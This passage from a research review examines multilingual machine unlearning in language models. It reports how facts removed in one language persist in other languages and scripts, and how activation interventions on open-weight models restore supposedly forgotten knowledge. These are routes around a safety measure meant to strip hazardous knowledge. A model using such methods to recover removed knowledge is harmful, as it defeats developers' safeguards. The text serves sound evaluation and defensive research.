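| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 68% | 65% |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 82% | 78% |

Unlearning in English removed most of the knowledge in French, Indonesian and Korean, but well under half of it in Japanese, Hebrew, Arabic, Farsi and Hindi. The raw probabilities can mislead, however. The reference model gave the Hindi answers a probability of 0.31 even though it had not been trained on the authors in any language, perhaps because it splits Hindi words into many small, predictable pieces.

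Residual access is an average per token, so a value of 78% doesn't mean that the model still gives 78% of the answers. Small losses multiply over a sentence. For an answer of 20 tokens, an average of 0.98 gives the exact sentence a probability of about 67%, while an average of 0.78 gives it less than 1%. The model could still produce the key word, such as the name of a prize, in a different sentence. In one of Farashah and colleagues' examples, the model unlearned in English invented a prize when asked in English which award a certain author had won, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

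Even in English, unlearning was less complete than the 0.00 suggests. The same table reports a truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. In English, this ratio was 0.48 before unlearning and only 0.51 after, compared with 0.67 for the reference model, which had less basis for favouring the correct answer. The unlearned model had become very unlikely to produce the original answer, but it still favoured true statements about the authors over false ones almost as much as before.

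The choice of method affects the amount of leakage far more than its pattern across languages. Farashah and colleagues repeated the experiment with negative preference optimisation, the method that SimNPO simplifies. The two sets of results correlate across language pairs (r = 0.91), but negative preference optimisation caused less forgetting. After English unlearning, the probability was 0.25 in English, 0.68 in French and 0.96 in Hindi. The method also did much less harm to what the model was supposed to keep, lowering the probability of the retained English answers from 0.98 to 0.96, compared with 0.74 after gradient difference. Some of the apparent transfer to French may therefore be a side effect of harsher training.

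Farashah and colleagues emphasise that transfer between languages is asymmetric. Their main example is that unlearning in Russian affected English more than the reverse, a result from a version of gradient difference with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. With plain gradient difference, the probability of the answers in the other language was 0.45 in both directions. The two directions were also similar for most languages paired with English, as the last two columns of the table show. Farashah and colleagues describe the effect of Arabic unlearning on Farsi as marginal, but with the drift penalty it cut the probability of the Farsi answers from 0.91 to 0.41. Some asymmetry is likely, but these examples overstate it, and the tables give no margins of error.

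### National stereotypes

The second part of Farashah and colleagues' study had a much more encouraging result. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, into multiple-choice questions in the same ten languages. In one question, the model has to choose where a "wealthy" person comes from, and the options are four nationalities or regions and "Unknown". Training penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown". After training in English alone, the model chose stereotyped answers much less often in every language tested.

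The stereotypes came from Aya's original training, so nobody knows which languages the model learned them in. The model also started with different levels of bias in different languages, which makes the size of the transfer hard to judge. Farashah and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations shared between languages. Another reason may be that the training taught the model to answer "Unknown" instead. Choosing "Unknown" when a question asks about nationality is a general habit, like the trained refusals that carried over to Spanish and Russian in Liao and colleagues' experiment, whereas forgetting an author's birthplace requires a change to one specific fact.

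Hazardous knowledge, like stereotypes, is spread over many documents in a model's original training data, and Farashah and colleagues put dangerous instructions in the same category as stereotypes. But hazardous knowledge consists of facts, as in the author test, and a model that learns to choose "Unknown" may still retain them. The less encouraging results from the author test are therefore probably the better guide for removing knowledge.

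### Amount of training text or similarity of languages

Lu and Koehn mainly describe their results by comparing high-resource and low-resource languages. Farashah and colleagues object that the amount of text is not enough to explain which languages share forgetting. They rated their languages from 3 to 5, where 5 means the most text available. After English unlearning, residual access averaged 46% for French, Arabic and Japanese (rated 5), 46% for Russian, Farsi and Korean (rated 4), and 56% for Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian (rated 3). Indonesian did far better than Arabic despite its lower rating.

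They then compared the results with three measures of how far apart languages are from URIEL, a database of language features. Syntactic distance, which compares grammatical features such as word order, best predicted how much survived, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.40 depending on the method. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the inventory of speech sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for differences in the rules for combining sounds.

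Syntax is the best of three fairly weak predictors, and its correlation of 0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation between language pairs. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten languages, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent observations would. Japanese and Korean fit the syntactic explanation well. They have similar grammar but different scripts, and unlearning in either one cut the probability in the other to about 0.3. But forgetting transferred about as easily between English and Korean, whose grammar differs greatly.

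A shared script may matter as much as syntax, but Farashah and colleagues did not include script in their distances between languages. Of their languages, only English, French and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet. Unlearning in one of these three left an average probability of 0.29 in the other two, compared with 0.62 across all other pairs of languages. This may be because an invented author's name looks much the same in English and Indonesian but different in Hindi. If so, script may matter less for hazardous biology, where knowledge doesn't depend on a single name.

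Lu and Koehn's additional test of related languages supports the same conclusion. Using Dutch articles to unlearn claims planted in German eliminated 27 false answers to German questions, while using Hindi articles eliminated only 3 false answers to Urdu questions. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* chose its languages to separate the effects of language family and script. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The facts came from TOFU, and unlearning trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. For facts learned and tested in the same language, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points from 99, the German score by 41 from 90, and the Russian score by 10 from 95. The Chinese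 score did not measurably change from 82. The paper concludes that transfer is strongest when languages share both family and script, but in this experiment Turkish lost more than German.

These results also give some support to the paper's suggestion that a language with a large share of the training text has more influence on the others. Unlearning in German lowered the score for facts learned in English by 17 points, and unlearning in Turkish lowered it by 16, both smaller drops than unlearning in English caused in those languages. Chinese should then have had a similar influence, but unlearning in Chinese lowered German scores by 3 points and Turkish scores by 17, while unlearning in German lowered Turkish scores by 29. English may be a special case because many models seem to process other languages partly through it.

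The two sides disagree less than Farashah and colleagues imply. Lu and Koehn also observed that false claims spread less to English questions when the claims' original language was less similar to English. Their high-resource group included three major European languages, so they could not fully separate the effect of the amount of text from that of similarity to English. Farashah and colleagues included only languages that Aya supports, so their results can't rule out an effect of very scarce training text in languages like Hausa. Ruling that out would require tests in many more languages.

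The predictors may also differ between models. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 often transferred between closely related languages and weakened across scripts, but the pattern and size of the transfer varied by model. Similarity to the unlearning language is therefore a reasonable guide to which languages to test first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify leaving a language untested.

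### Unlearning in several languages at once

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made the first attempt at a remedy in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They had found that unlearning in English barely changed how well the multilingual model BLOOM predicted the same sentences in other languages. Their method, LINGTEA, uses examples to forget and examples to retain in many languages, and picks a language at random as training proceeds. It takes about as long as unlearning in one language.

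The main difficulty is preserving the model's general ability in languages it knows to very different degrees. A common solution is to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model, but this is poor guidance where the original was weak. LINGTEA therefore combines two losses:

retain loss = κ · (difference from the original model's predictions) + (1 − κ) · (usual prediction loss)

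The weight κ is the average probability that the original model assigns to the example's tokens. The new model mostly imitates the original when κ is high and mostly learns from the text itself when κ is low.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 32 everyday facts in nine languages. The largest BLOOM model they used, with three billion parameters, could complete 50.0% of the facts in English before unlearning and 19.8% afterwards. In five other high-resource languages, the average fell from 24.4% to 6.3%. Accuracy on other English facts stayed at about 47%. A simpler method using the same multilingual examples reduced completion of the targeted facts in English slightly further, to 16.7%, but lowered accuracy on other facts to 40.8%.

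A second test, on translated sentences, is harder to interpret because the same model may never have memorised the English sentences it was supposed to forget. Before unlearning, it predicted the next token correctly 35.8% of the time in those sentences and 36.6% of the time in comparable sentences outside the forget set.

Choi and colleagues measured forgetting only in languages they had also used for unlearning. Their results show that a developer can unlearn in about ten languages together, but not what happens in a language left out of the unlearning. They also found that forgetting became harder as they increased the number of examples from 32 to as many as 128, and a forget set for hazardous biology would contain thousands of documents.

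Lu and Koehn's successful mixture needs only two languages, but the developer has to know which language the knowledge came from. They report that a mixture of more languages also works if it includes English and the original language. To identify the original language, they suggest measuring the text's perplexity, which falls toward 1 as a model predicts the text better. The false articles in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 for the model trained on them and 3.43 for the original Llama 3. The German translation showed no such drop. The method worked here because Lu and Koehn had the false articles and had trained the model on twenty versions of each claim. A developer searching for a hazardous document that a filter missed is unlikely to have its text or to have trained the model on so many versions of it.

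## The same facts tested in 174 languages

The experiments with false news and invented authors tested nine or ten languages each, but a user can write to a model in any language. Skow and colleagues tested invented facts in 174 combinations of language and script, so Chinese, for example, counts twice, once in simplified and once in traditional characters. They class 27 as high-resource, 46 as medium-resource and 101 as low-resource.

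### Learning, unlearning and testing

The main results use TOFU's invented authors, 20 of whom the models had to forget. Later tests add stories, biographies and news reports, but none of the material in any of these tests is hazardous.

Skow and colleagues fine-tuned 27 copies, one per language, of each of three small models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They then used SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to make each copy unlearn the 20 authors, which produced 243 unlearned models. Another 44, based on copies of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages, bring the total to 287. Each copy also has a reference model, fine-tuned only on the other 180 authors.

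They then measured the right answer's average probability per token, varying the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. For a copy that learned the facts in German, one test uses German for both, another pairs a Swahili question with a German answer, and another uses Swahili for both. Each of the 243 models unlearned the facts in the language it had learned them in. This favours the developer, since Lu and Koehn found that unlearning in English works less well on claims a model learned in another language.

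GPT-5.2 translated the questions and answers. Across 40 languages, a second model rated GPT-5.2's translations above those of NLLB, a dedicated translation system, 94.8% of the time on average. Skow and colleagues acknowledge that translations into low-resource languages are hard to check because good evaluation data is scarce.

Facts that a model has only just learned may be unusually easy to remove. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, using models that process both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from their original training, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented ones collapsed during the first pass through the unlearning data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. They argue that unlearning can simply reverse recent fine-tuning, whereas older knowledge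 is entangled with other things the model knows. Models learn virology in their original training, so it is probably harder to remove than facts about invented authors.

### Stopping every method at the same point

Skow and colleagues calculate residual access (R) separately for each combination of question and answer language. R is the share of the gap between the trained and reference models that remains after unlearning. Suppose the trained model gives the correct Swahili answers an average probability of 0.30, the reference model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.25. Then R is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 75%, and removal is the remaining 25%.

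The reference model's score is the baseline because a model can answer some questions about authors it has never encountered. According to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a considerable portion of a reference model's answers to TOFU's forget questions contain the right information, perhaps because the invented authors resemble one another.

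During each unlearning run, Skow and colleagues saved the model frequently and kept the first version that had closed at least 95% of the gap to the reference model in the source language. With several source languages, the average had to reach 95% and each language at least 90%. Without such a rule, a method could appear to prevent leakage just because longer training had left the model producing gibberish, or appear to preserve other knowledge because it had hardly removed anything.

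Training settings can reverse a comparison between methods. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly outperformed another method at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but did much worse than that method at a rate five times higher.

Other researchers match methods on how much they preserve. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend the parameters of the original and unlearned models until performance on other data recovers. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, tune each method so that the probability of the retained answers is 90% of its original level. Matching on preservation suits a developer choosing between methods, but it makes leakage hard to interpret. One of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons includes gradient ascent, which only makes the answers to be forgotten less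 likely. In the unlearning languages, those answers still had a probability of 0.93 after gradient ascent, compared with 0.50 after LINGTEA. Gradient ascent also left a higher probability in the held-out languages, mostly because it had removed so little in any language. Matching methods on how much they forget in the source language avoids this problem.

### What remained in other languages

The table gives the average removal for models that learned the facts in one language.

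| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with question and answer in the source language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

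In the source language, RMU matched the reference model almost exactly, so a developer who tested only that language would find nothing wrong. But when both the question and the answer were in another language, RMU removed an average of 63.5% of the access. Removal reached 90% in only 18% of the languages, and in the worst one about three quarters of the original access remained. Stopping the unlearning too early can't explain this, because RMU had removed slightly more than SimNPO in the source language.

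Translating only the question recovered much less, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* suggests why. It tested questions in one language with an instruction to reply in the language in which the model had learned the facts. Scores rose considerably, so the model could often retrieve a fact from a foreign-language question but not express it in that language. Forgetting also tended to transfer more between language pairs where this instruction raised scores more (r = 0.50). To answer a Swahili question in German, the model therefore probably has to produce the same German words that unlearning has made improbable, whereas a Swahili answer uses words that the unlearning examples never contained.

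The percentages also don't show how little knowledge there sometimes was to remove. The average gain from fine-tuning was 0.47 with only the question translated and 0.09 with both question and answer translated. After RMU, roughly 0.04 and 0.03 remained, so the two kinds of question may leak similar amounts in absolute terms. Even before unlearning, only about half of the 174 languages gave meaningful access to the facts with both translated, and for Llama the share was 30%.

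Leakage is much greater when a model has learned the same fact in several languages. Skow and colleagues also taught models the facts in six languages at once, using three sets of six. In two of these sets, unlearning with SimNPO in English alone left 72% to 77% of the access in the other five languages, compared with an average of 18% for models that had learned the facts in only one language. This may also explain why gradient difference left so much more knowledge in Farashah and colleagues' experiment, where the model had learned every fact in all ten languages. Biology is published in many languages, so the models taught in six are probably the better guide to hazardous knowledge.

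### Removal above 100%

Gradient difference averages above 100% because it often made the right answer less probable than in a model that had never seen the facts. In the Swahili example, a fall to 0.08 would give an R of −10%, or 110% removal. The goal is to match the reference model, so this is over-suppression, and it can be a sign of wider damage. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, answers about forgotten facts after gradient ascent scored 0.02 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 0.21 for the reference model. But the score for facts the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 0.76 to 0.02.

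Knowledge can still leak in some languages when average removal is above 100%, because excessive suppression in other languages can offset incomplete removal. After unlearning with gradient difference, removal was below 90% in 29% of languages.

### The hardest languages

For each method, Skow and colleagues took 70 of the unlearned models and identified the language with the most residual access in each. They counted a language only if the trained model gave the answers in that language a probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 more than the reference model did. Without these thresholds, a tiny change in probability could produce a huge change in R.

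After RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 models, followed by English for 10, Arabic for 6 and simplified Chinese for 4. The results for SimNPO and gradient difference were more scattered, and no language was the worst for more than five models. The languages that were most often worst under those two methods included low-resource ones such as Kamba and Wolof, but also Russian and simplified Chinese.

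Some of the low-resource cases may be due to chance, because picking the worst of dozens of languages favours those with small, noisy gaps. Russian comes up too often after RMU for chance to explain it. Russian also matters more for misuse, because the models are fluent enough in it to express the knowledge they contain. On a reading comprehension test, the original Qwen3-4B scored 85% in Russian and 90% in Chinese, but 30% in Somali. Skow and colleagues do not explain why Russian is so difficult.

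Hwang and colleagues also looked for patterns in leakage by script and by amount of training text. They applied unlearning in four languages at a time and tested four others. Some patterns held for a particular model and choice of unlearning languages, but none held generally, so a developer can't assume that leakage is confined to rare languages or unfamiliar scripts.

### Script and wording

People write Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, so it can be used to test the effect of script alone. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using romanised Hindi questions with answers in Devanagari. For one question, about an invented author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

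The same thing happened in the other direction, across two models and two methods. Unlearning suppressed the answer far more when the test question used the same script as the unlearning questions. The extra suppression was equivalent to dividing the answer's probability by about 400 with SimNPO and by about 4,000 with RMU.

This result is hard to reconcile with the main table, where translating only the question left less than 10% of the access. The Hindi runs all lasted 100 training steps instead of stopping at a set amount of forgetting, so they may have ended sooner. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular forms of a question and not its meaning, which the Hindi runs support much better than the main table does.

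*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* also reports a smaller effect of script. The researchers unlearned TOFU authors in English, then tested whether the model's behaviour differed statistically from a reference model's, counting a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. Llama 3 passed in romanised Hindi (0.174) but failed in native script (0.040). Aya 23 showed the same pattern in Hindi and in Chinese, where it passed in pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters) but failed in characters. Before unlearning, all these p-values were below one in a billion, so even the failures reflect substantial forgetting.

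Changing the wording within a language had a smaller effect. Skow and colleagues rephrased the English questions in up to 24 ways, for example by changing the word order or using synonyms. After unlearning, the right answer had a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me the full name", compared with 0.621 when the question began "What is the full name". Changing the modal verb worked best most often, but its advantage was even larger before unlearning, so some wordings may be easier for the models regardless of unlearning.

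*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that rewording a prompt rarely brought back a forgotten fact in the model's written answers. It changed the answers' average overlap with the correct text by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. This suggests that developers gain more by testing another language or script than another English phrasing.

### Choosing a few languages for unlearning

Skow and colleagues propose COVER, a remedy for developers who can unlearn in only a few languages. COVER selects which languages to unlearn in, while other remedies select which layers of the model to change. It measures how closely the model aligns languages with each other, whereas Farashah and colleagues compared languages by their linguistic features.

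It uses harmless facts translated into every candidate language. The model processes each question, and COVER compares the activations at the final token. For a source language s and another language t, it calculates a margin:

margin(s→t) = average over facts of [similarity between a fact in s and the same fact in t − similarity between it and the closest different fact in t]

A high margin means that the model recognises the two versions as the same fact and doesn't just treat all text in the two languages as alike. COVER then scores a set S of source languages by how well its best member matches each held-out language:

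coverage(S) = average over held-out languages t of the largest margin(s→t) for any s in S

COVER scores the source languages as a set because two good ones may align well with the same other languages. If English and German both align well with Spanish but poorly with Nepali, adding Hindi to English may help more than adding German. A second version of COVER combines six statistics about the margins, weighted using results from earlier unlearning runs. For Tiny Aya and Qwen, it selected the same languages as the simple formula.

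In the main test, models learned facts in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, then unlearned them in three of these languages with SimNPO. For new sets of facts, unlearning in the three languages COVER chose left between 7.8% and 27.3% less residual access in the other three than the average of all 20 possible choices. The improvement was largest for Tiny Aya, from 39.2% to 28.5%, and smallest for Llama, from 48.7% to 44.9%, a gain smaller than Llama's variation between training runs. In the same Llama test, reusing the best languages from an earlier set of facts reduced access by about three times as much as COVER's choice.

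COVER is therefore better than picking languages at random, but it left between 27% and 45% of the original access in the held-out languages. Its main practical advantage is that it chooses languages using harmless facts, so it needs no hazardous text in the held-out ones.

Measuring only the probability of the expected answer can understate how much a model still reveals. Hwang and colleagues tested LINGTEA, Choi and colleagues' multilingual method, in languages left out of the unlearning. It outperformed three older methods there on 72 of 84 measures. In one test on Gemma3-12B, it cut the probability of the expected answers in the held-out languages from 0.56 to 0.26, but the share of correct written answers fell only from 77% to 73%. A model can also give the answer in another language. After unlearning, one model answered an English question with "lobos", Spanish for "wolves".

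Skow and colleagues therefore had another model judge written answers, counting a disclosure in any language. For these tests, the models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. After unlearning in COVER's three languages, about a quarter of the answers across all six still revealed everything the models should have forgotten. About half revealed at least something. That is probably an underestimate, because in a check against a human rater, the judge's rate of any disclosure was 11 percentage points lower than the human's.

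COVER helped less with real news. Skow and colleagues used 100 news documents that people had translated into eight languages, which removes the doubts about machine translation. COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when prompts came from the beginning of a document, but by only 2.0% and 0.9% when they came from the middle. The models also became less accurate at reproducing the documents they were supposed to keep. These small gains are discouraging because news is closer than invented biographies to the long, overlapping texts from which a model learns biology.

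### The cost of unlearning in every language

As an alternative, Skow and colleagues took all nine models taught in six languages and tried unlearning the facts in every language each model had learned them in. The table compares this with unlearning in English alone and in the best three languages, which they identified only after trying every combination.

| Languages used for unlearning | Forgotten facts fully revealed | Gibberish in answers about forgotten facts | Fall in probability of retained answers |
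|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages removed the most knowledge but produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. It also damaged retained facts more than unlearning in the best three languages did. Skow and colleagues conclude that unlearning in every language is undesirable as well as hard to scale.

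The case against unlearning facts in every language in which the model learned them is weaker for hazardous knowledge. The gibberish appeared in answers about facts that the model was supposed to forget, and a developer might accept nonsense in reply to a question about weapons. The damage to retained facts was almost the same as with unlearning in English alone, while full disclosure was about a quarter as common. Even so, nearly one answer in seven still revealed everything.

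## Where in the network the knowledge survives

A developer who can't unlearn in every language needs unlearning in a few languages to carry over to the rest. Languages seem to share a space of concepts, probably in the model's middle layers. If a fact passes through this shared space, disrupting the space should affect every language at once.

Three studies from 2026 looked inside unlearned models for a processing stage shared across languages. Two report that unlearning can affect this stage and make a model forget in many languages. The third found the stage mostly intact after unlearning and restored much of the knowledge. One study removed high-school chemistry and the other two removed facts about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, so none tested hazardous knowledge.

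### Changing one layer at a time

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) tests whether it matters which layer unlearning changes. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and RMU, which pushes the model's activations on text to be forgotten towards a random target. Each run changed the parameters of only one layer. The unlearning examples were in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the held-out languages were German, French, Hindi and Italian.

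The forget set consisted of 203 high-school chemistry questions, which stood in for hazardous knowledge. The retain set had 2,000 questions on world history and law. Before unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all these questions in all seven languages. They then used the same questions to choose the layer, unlearn and test the result. The experiment therefore measures whether unlearning removes answers the model has just memorised, and doesn't show whether it would remove an understanding of chemistry acquired over the model's whole training.

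The table gives the average accuracy for each group of languages.

| Layer changed | Chemistry, unlearning languages | Chemistry, held-out languages | History and law, unlearning languages | History and law, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78% | 73% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
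| 30 | 77% | 72% | 69% | 52% |

Changing layer 2 cut accuracy on the English chemistry questions from 86% to 2%, but it also cut German accuracy on history and law from 58% to 1%. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Changing the middle layers gave by far the best results. After a change to layer 16, the model answered no chemistry questions correctly in any of the seven languages but kept nearly all of its accuracy on the other subjects.

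The damage from layer 2 may come from the choice of languages in the retain set, since RMU's retain loss protected only English, Spanish and Portuguese text. German activations in an early layer may differ too much from English ones to benefit from that protection. The languages look more alike in a middle layer, so protecting the English text there would also protect the German.

### Finding the layers where languages align

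The researchers call their method MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure). It uses two measurements to choose a layer before any unlearning takes place.

The first, centered kernel alignment (CKA), shows whether the model organises the same set of questions in the same way in two languages. For each language, the researchers build a table of how similar the activations for every pair of questions are. If K is the table for English and L the table for Hindi, then:

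CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how closely two tables agree. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when questions that resemble each other in English also do so in Hindi. A layer's alignment is its average CKA over all pairs of languages.

The second measurement, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), shows whether the model groups text by language:

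LRDS = average similarity of unrelated questions in the same language − average similarity of unrelated questions in different languages

A value near zero means that two unrelated questions are barely more alike when they share a language. MUTE keeps the layers whose alignment is at least the model's average and whose LRDS is at most α times the lowest LRDS of any layer. With α set to 2.5, this selects layers 8 to 23 of Llama. For RMU, MUTE then picks the earliest of these layers where alignment is close to its peak (layer 9 in Llama), so that the disruption passes through as many later layers as possible.

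The results in held-out languages are encouraging because the model had learned the chemistry answers directly in those languages, and learning a fact in several languages made leakage much worse in the experiments of Skow and colleagues. The choice of unlearning languages also mattered little here, since unlearning in German, French and Italian lowered chemistry accuracy to about 1% in all seven languages, including English. But six of the seven are European languages in the Latin alphabet, so the test provides little evidence about languages that the model aligns poorly.

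### How general the layer rule is

The rule works less well for other methods and models. With SimNPO, changing layer 2 did not cause a collapse, and accuracy on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%. Changing layer 3 removed nearly all the chemistry answers and preserved the other subjects about as well as changing layer 9 did, even though layer 3 lies outside the selected range. With SLUG, a method that makes a single large update, changing layer 9 reduced accuracy to zero on every subject, even though layer 9 lies inside the range.

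In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rule selected layers 19 to 24, but RMU worked considerably better at layer 12. It lowered average chemistry accuracy from 43% to 2% at layer 12 and to 16% at layer 19, with almost the same accuracy on history and law (12% compared with 13%). The rule also depends on α, which the researchers set separately for each model, between 1.5 and 4.4, and recommend choosing from a plot of the two measurements. In BLOOM, the third model, chemistry accuracy was at most 20% in any language even after fine-tuning, which is too low to show much about forgetting.

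Unlearning at layer 30 may have failed simply because training barely altered the model. Accuracy on history and law changed by less than one percentage point in every language. If training had pushed the chemistry activations at that layer towards a random target, the last two layers would have had little chance of producing the right answer. The researchers argue instead that the model has already retrieved the answer by layer 30, so a late change can't remove it. They report that the failure persisted when they varied the learning rate, the regularisation strength and the number of steps, so the cause is still uncertain.

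A comparison with RMU or SimNPO applied to all layers would show how much the choice of layer contributes. The researchers report such a comparison only for gradient ascent, which just lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. At one learning rate, it removed the chemistry answers but cut accuracy on history and law to 20%. At a lower rate, it preserved history and law but left chemistry accuracy at 56%. MUTE did much better than either run, but RMU's explicit protection of retained text may account for part of the difference.

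### What the inner readings show

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu conclude that MUTE removes knowledge and doesn't just block it from the output. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that takes activations h from an intermediate layer and passes them directly to the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities:

P(answer) = softmax(E · LayerNorm(h)), read at the answer's position

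E is the model's matrix for converting activations into words. If the correct answer has a high probability, the model has already computed it by that layer, in a form the final step can use. The table below gives the average reading for the correct chemistry answers.

| Language | Original Llama | After learning the questions | After changing layer 2 | After changing layer 9 | After changing layer 16 |
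|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0% | 29.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| German | 21.6% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Hindi | 21.9% | 25.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

A model that had lost the answers should have readings similar to those of the original Llama, which was never fine-tuned on these questions. The original Llama's readings are between 21% and 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The unlearned models' readings are far lower. This is the over-suppression that Skow and colleagues found with gradient difference, and it is better explained by damage to how the models handle chemistry questions than by loss of the answers.

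The logit lens also barely registers the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Fine-tuning raised English accuracy from 12% to 86% but raised the lens reading by only six percentage points. RMU replaces the activations on chemistry text with a pattern that the final step can't decode, so the reading will almost certainly be low whatever other information those activations contain.

The accuracy scores have a similar weakness. The original Llama scored 12% on the English chemistry questions and 5% on history and law, well below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often didn't answer in the required format. Scores of 0% to 2% after unlearning probably also mean that the model stopped giving usable answers. Doshi and Stickland's results on WMDP showed how much unusable answers can distort a comparison.

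Changing any one of layers 2, 4, 9 and 16 blocked nearly all the answers. Each change left the parameters of the other 31 layers untouched, so it could not have deleted facts stored there. If the facts were stored in layer 9, for example, changing layer 16 would have left them in place. The results make more sense if each change interrupts a process that runs through many layers.

The researchers didn't try to bring the answers back, whether by fine-tuning the unlearned models further or by any other method. They also tested only history and law as subjects the models should still know, so unlearning may have left the models unable to answer any science question.

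### Unchanged middle layers and restored answers

Chaoyi Xiang and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They experimented on TOFU in five languages and let training change every layer, so they could see afterwards where the model had changed.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B the same questions before and after unlearning and compared its activations layer by layer using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The activations hardly changed in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, although those for Chinese questions changed somewhat more than the others. Most of the difference appeared in the last third. In the early and middle layers, the similarity between the activations for an English question and for its translations also stayed about the same after unlearning. The researchers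 infer that the unlearned model still retrieves the fact in a form shared across languages, and that unlearning mainly interferes with turning it into words.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similar activations don't prove that the model retrieves the fact. Cosine similarity is high in these models even for unrelated questions, so only the differences between layers mean much. But a second comparison supports their interpretation. Unlearning moved the model's activations to a new position, about as far as before from those of the original model, which had never encountered the authors.

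Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on the running model that recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The researchers did not retrain the unlearned model or give it any of the removed answers. An intervention prepared only in English also restored answers in the other four languages, and one prepared only in Chinese worked about as well. Random interventions of the same size recovered much less. The approach also worked on Gemma after two other unlearning methods, with recovery scores of 42% to 81% for gradient ascent and 51% to 69% for negative preference optimisation.

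These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the intervention on the same facts they were trying to recover. The forget set had only 40 questions, about two authors. The approach also requires access to the model's internal activations, which users have with open-weight models but not with commercial chatbots. Even so, a model can't reliably reproduce an invented author's details unless it still contains them, so successful recovery is much stronger evidence that knowledge survived than a low score is evidence that it was removed.

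The late-layer pattern may partly reflect the main method. Training a model to answer "I don't know" teaches it a way of responding, so it isn't surprising that this affects the late layers, where the model selects its output words. The recovery results for the other two methods suggest that suppression is more general, but Xiang and colleagues tested neither RMU nor any other method that targets the middle layers, so their results don't directly refute MUTE.

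Xiang and colleagues' results don't contradict MUTE's failure at layer 30 either. The researchers recorded where activations differed after training had adjusted the whole model. Small changes to parameters in many layers can add up to a large difference near the output, but changing a single late layer might not have the same effect.

### Removing a shared part of the parameters

Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck looked for shared knowledge in the model's parameters instead of its activations. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, they translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, added versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, and had models forget 20 of the dataset's 200 authors.

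The UNLEARN method first trains one layer at a time on the facts to be removed, which identifies a small set of directions in parameter space, called a subspace, that encodes those facts. It then separates these directions from the ones that other tasks use. Finally, it subtracts what remains from the model.

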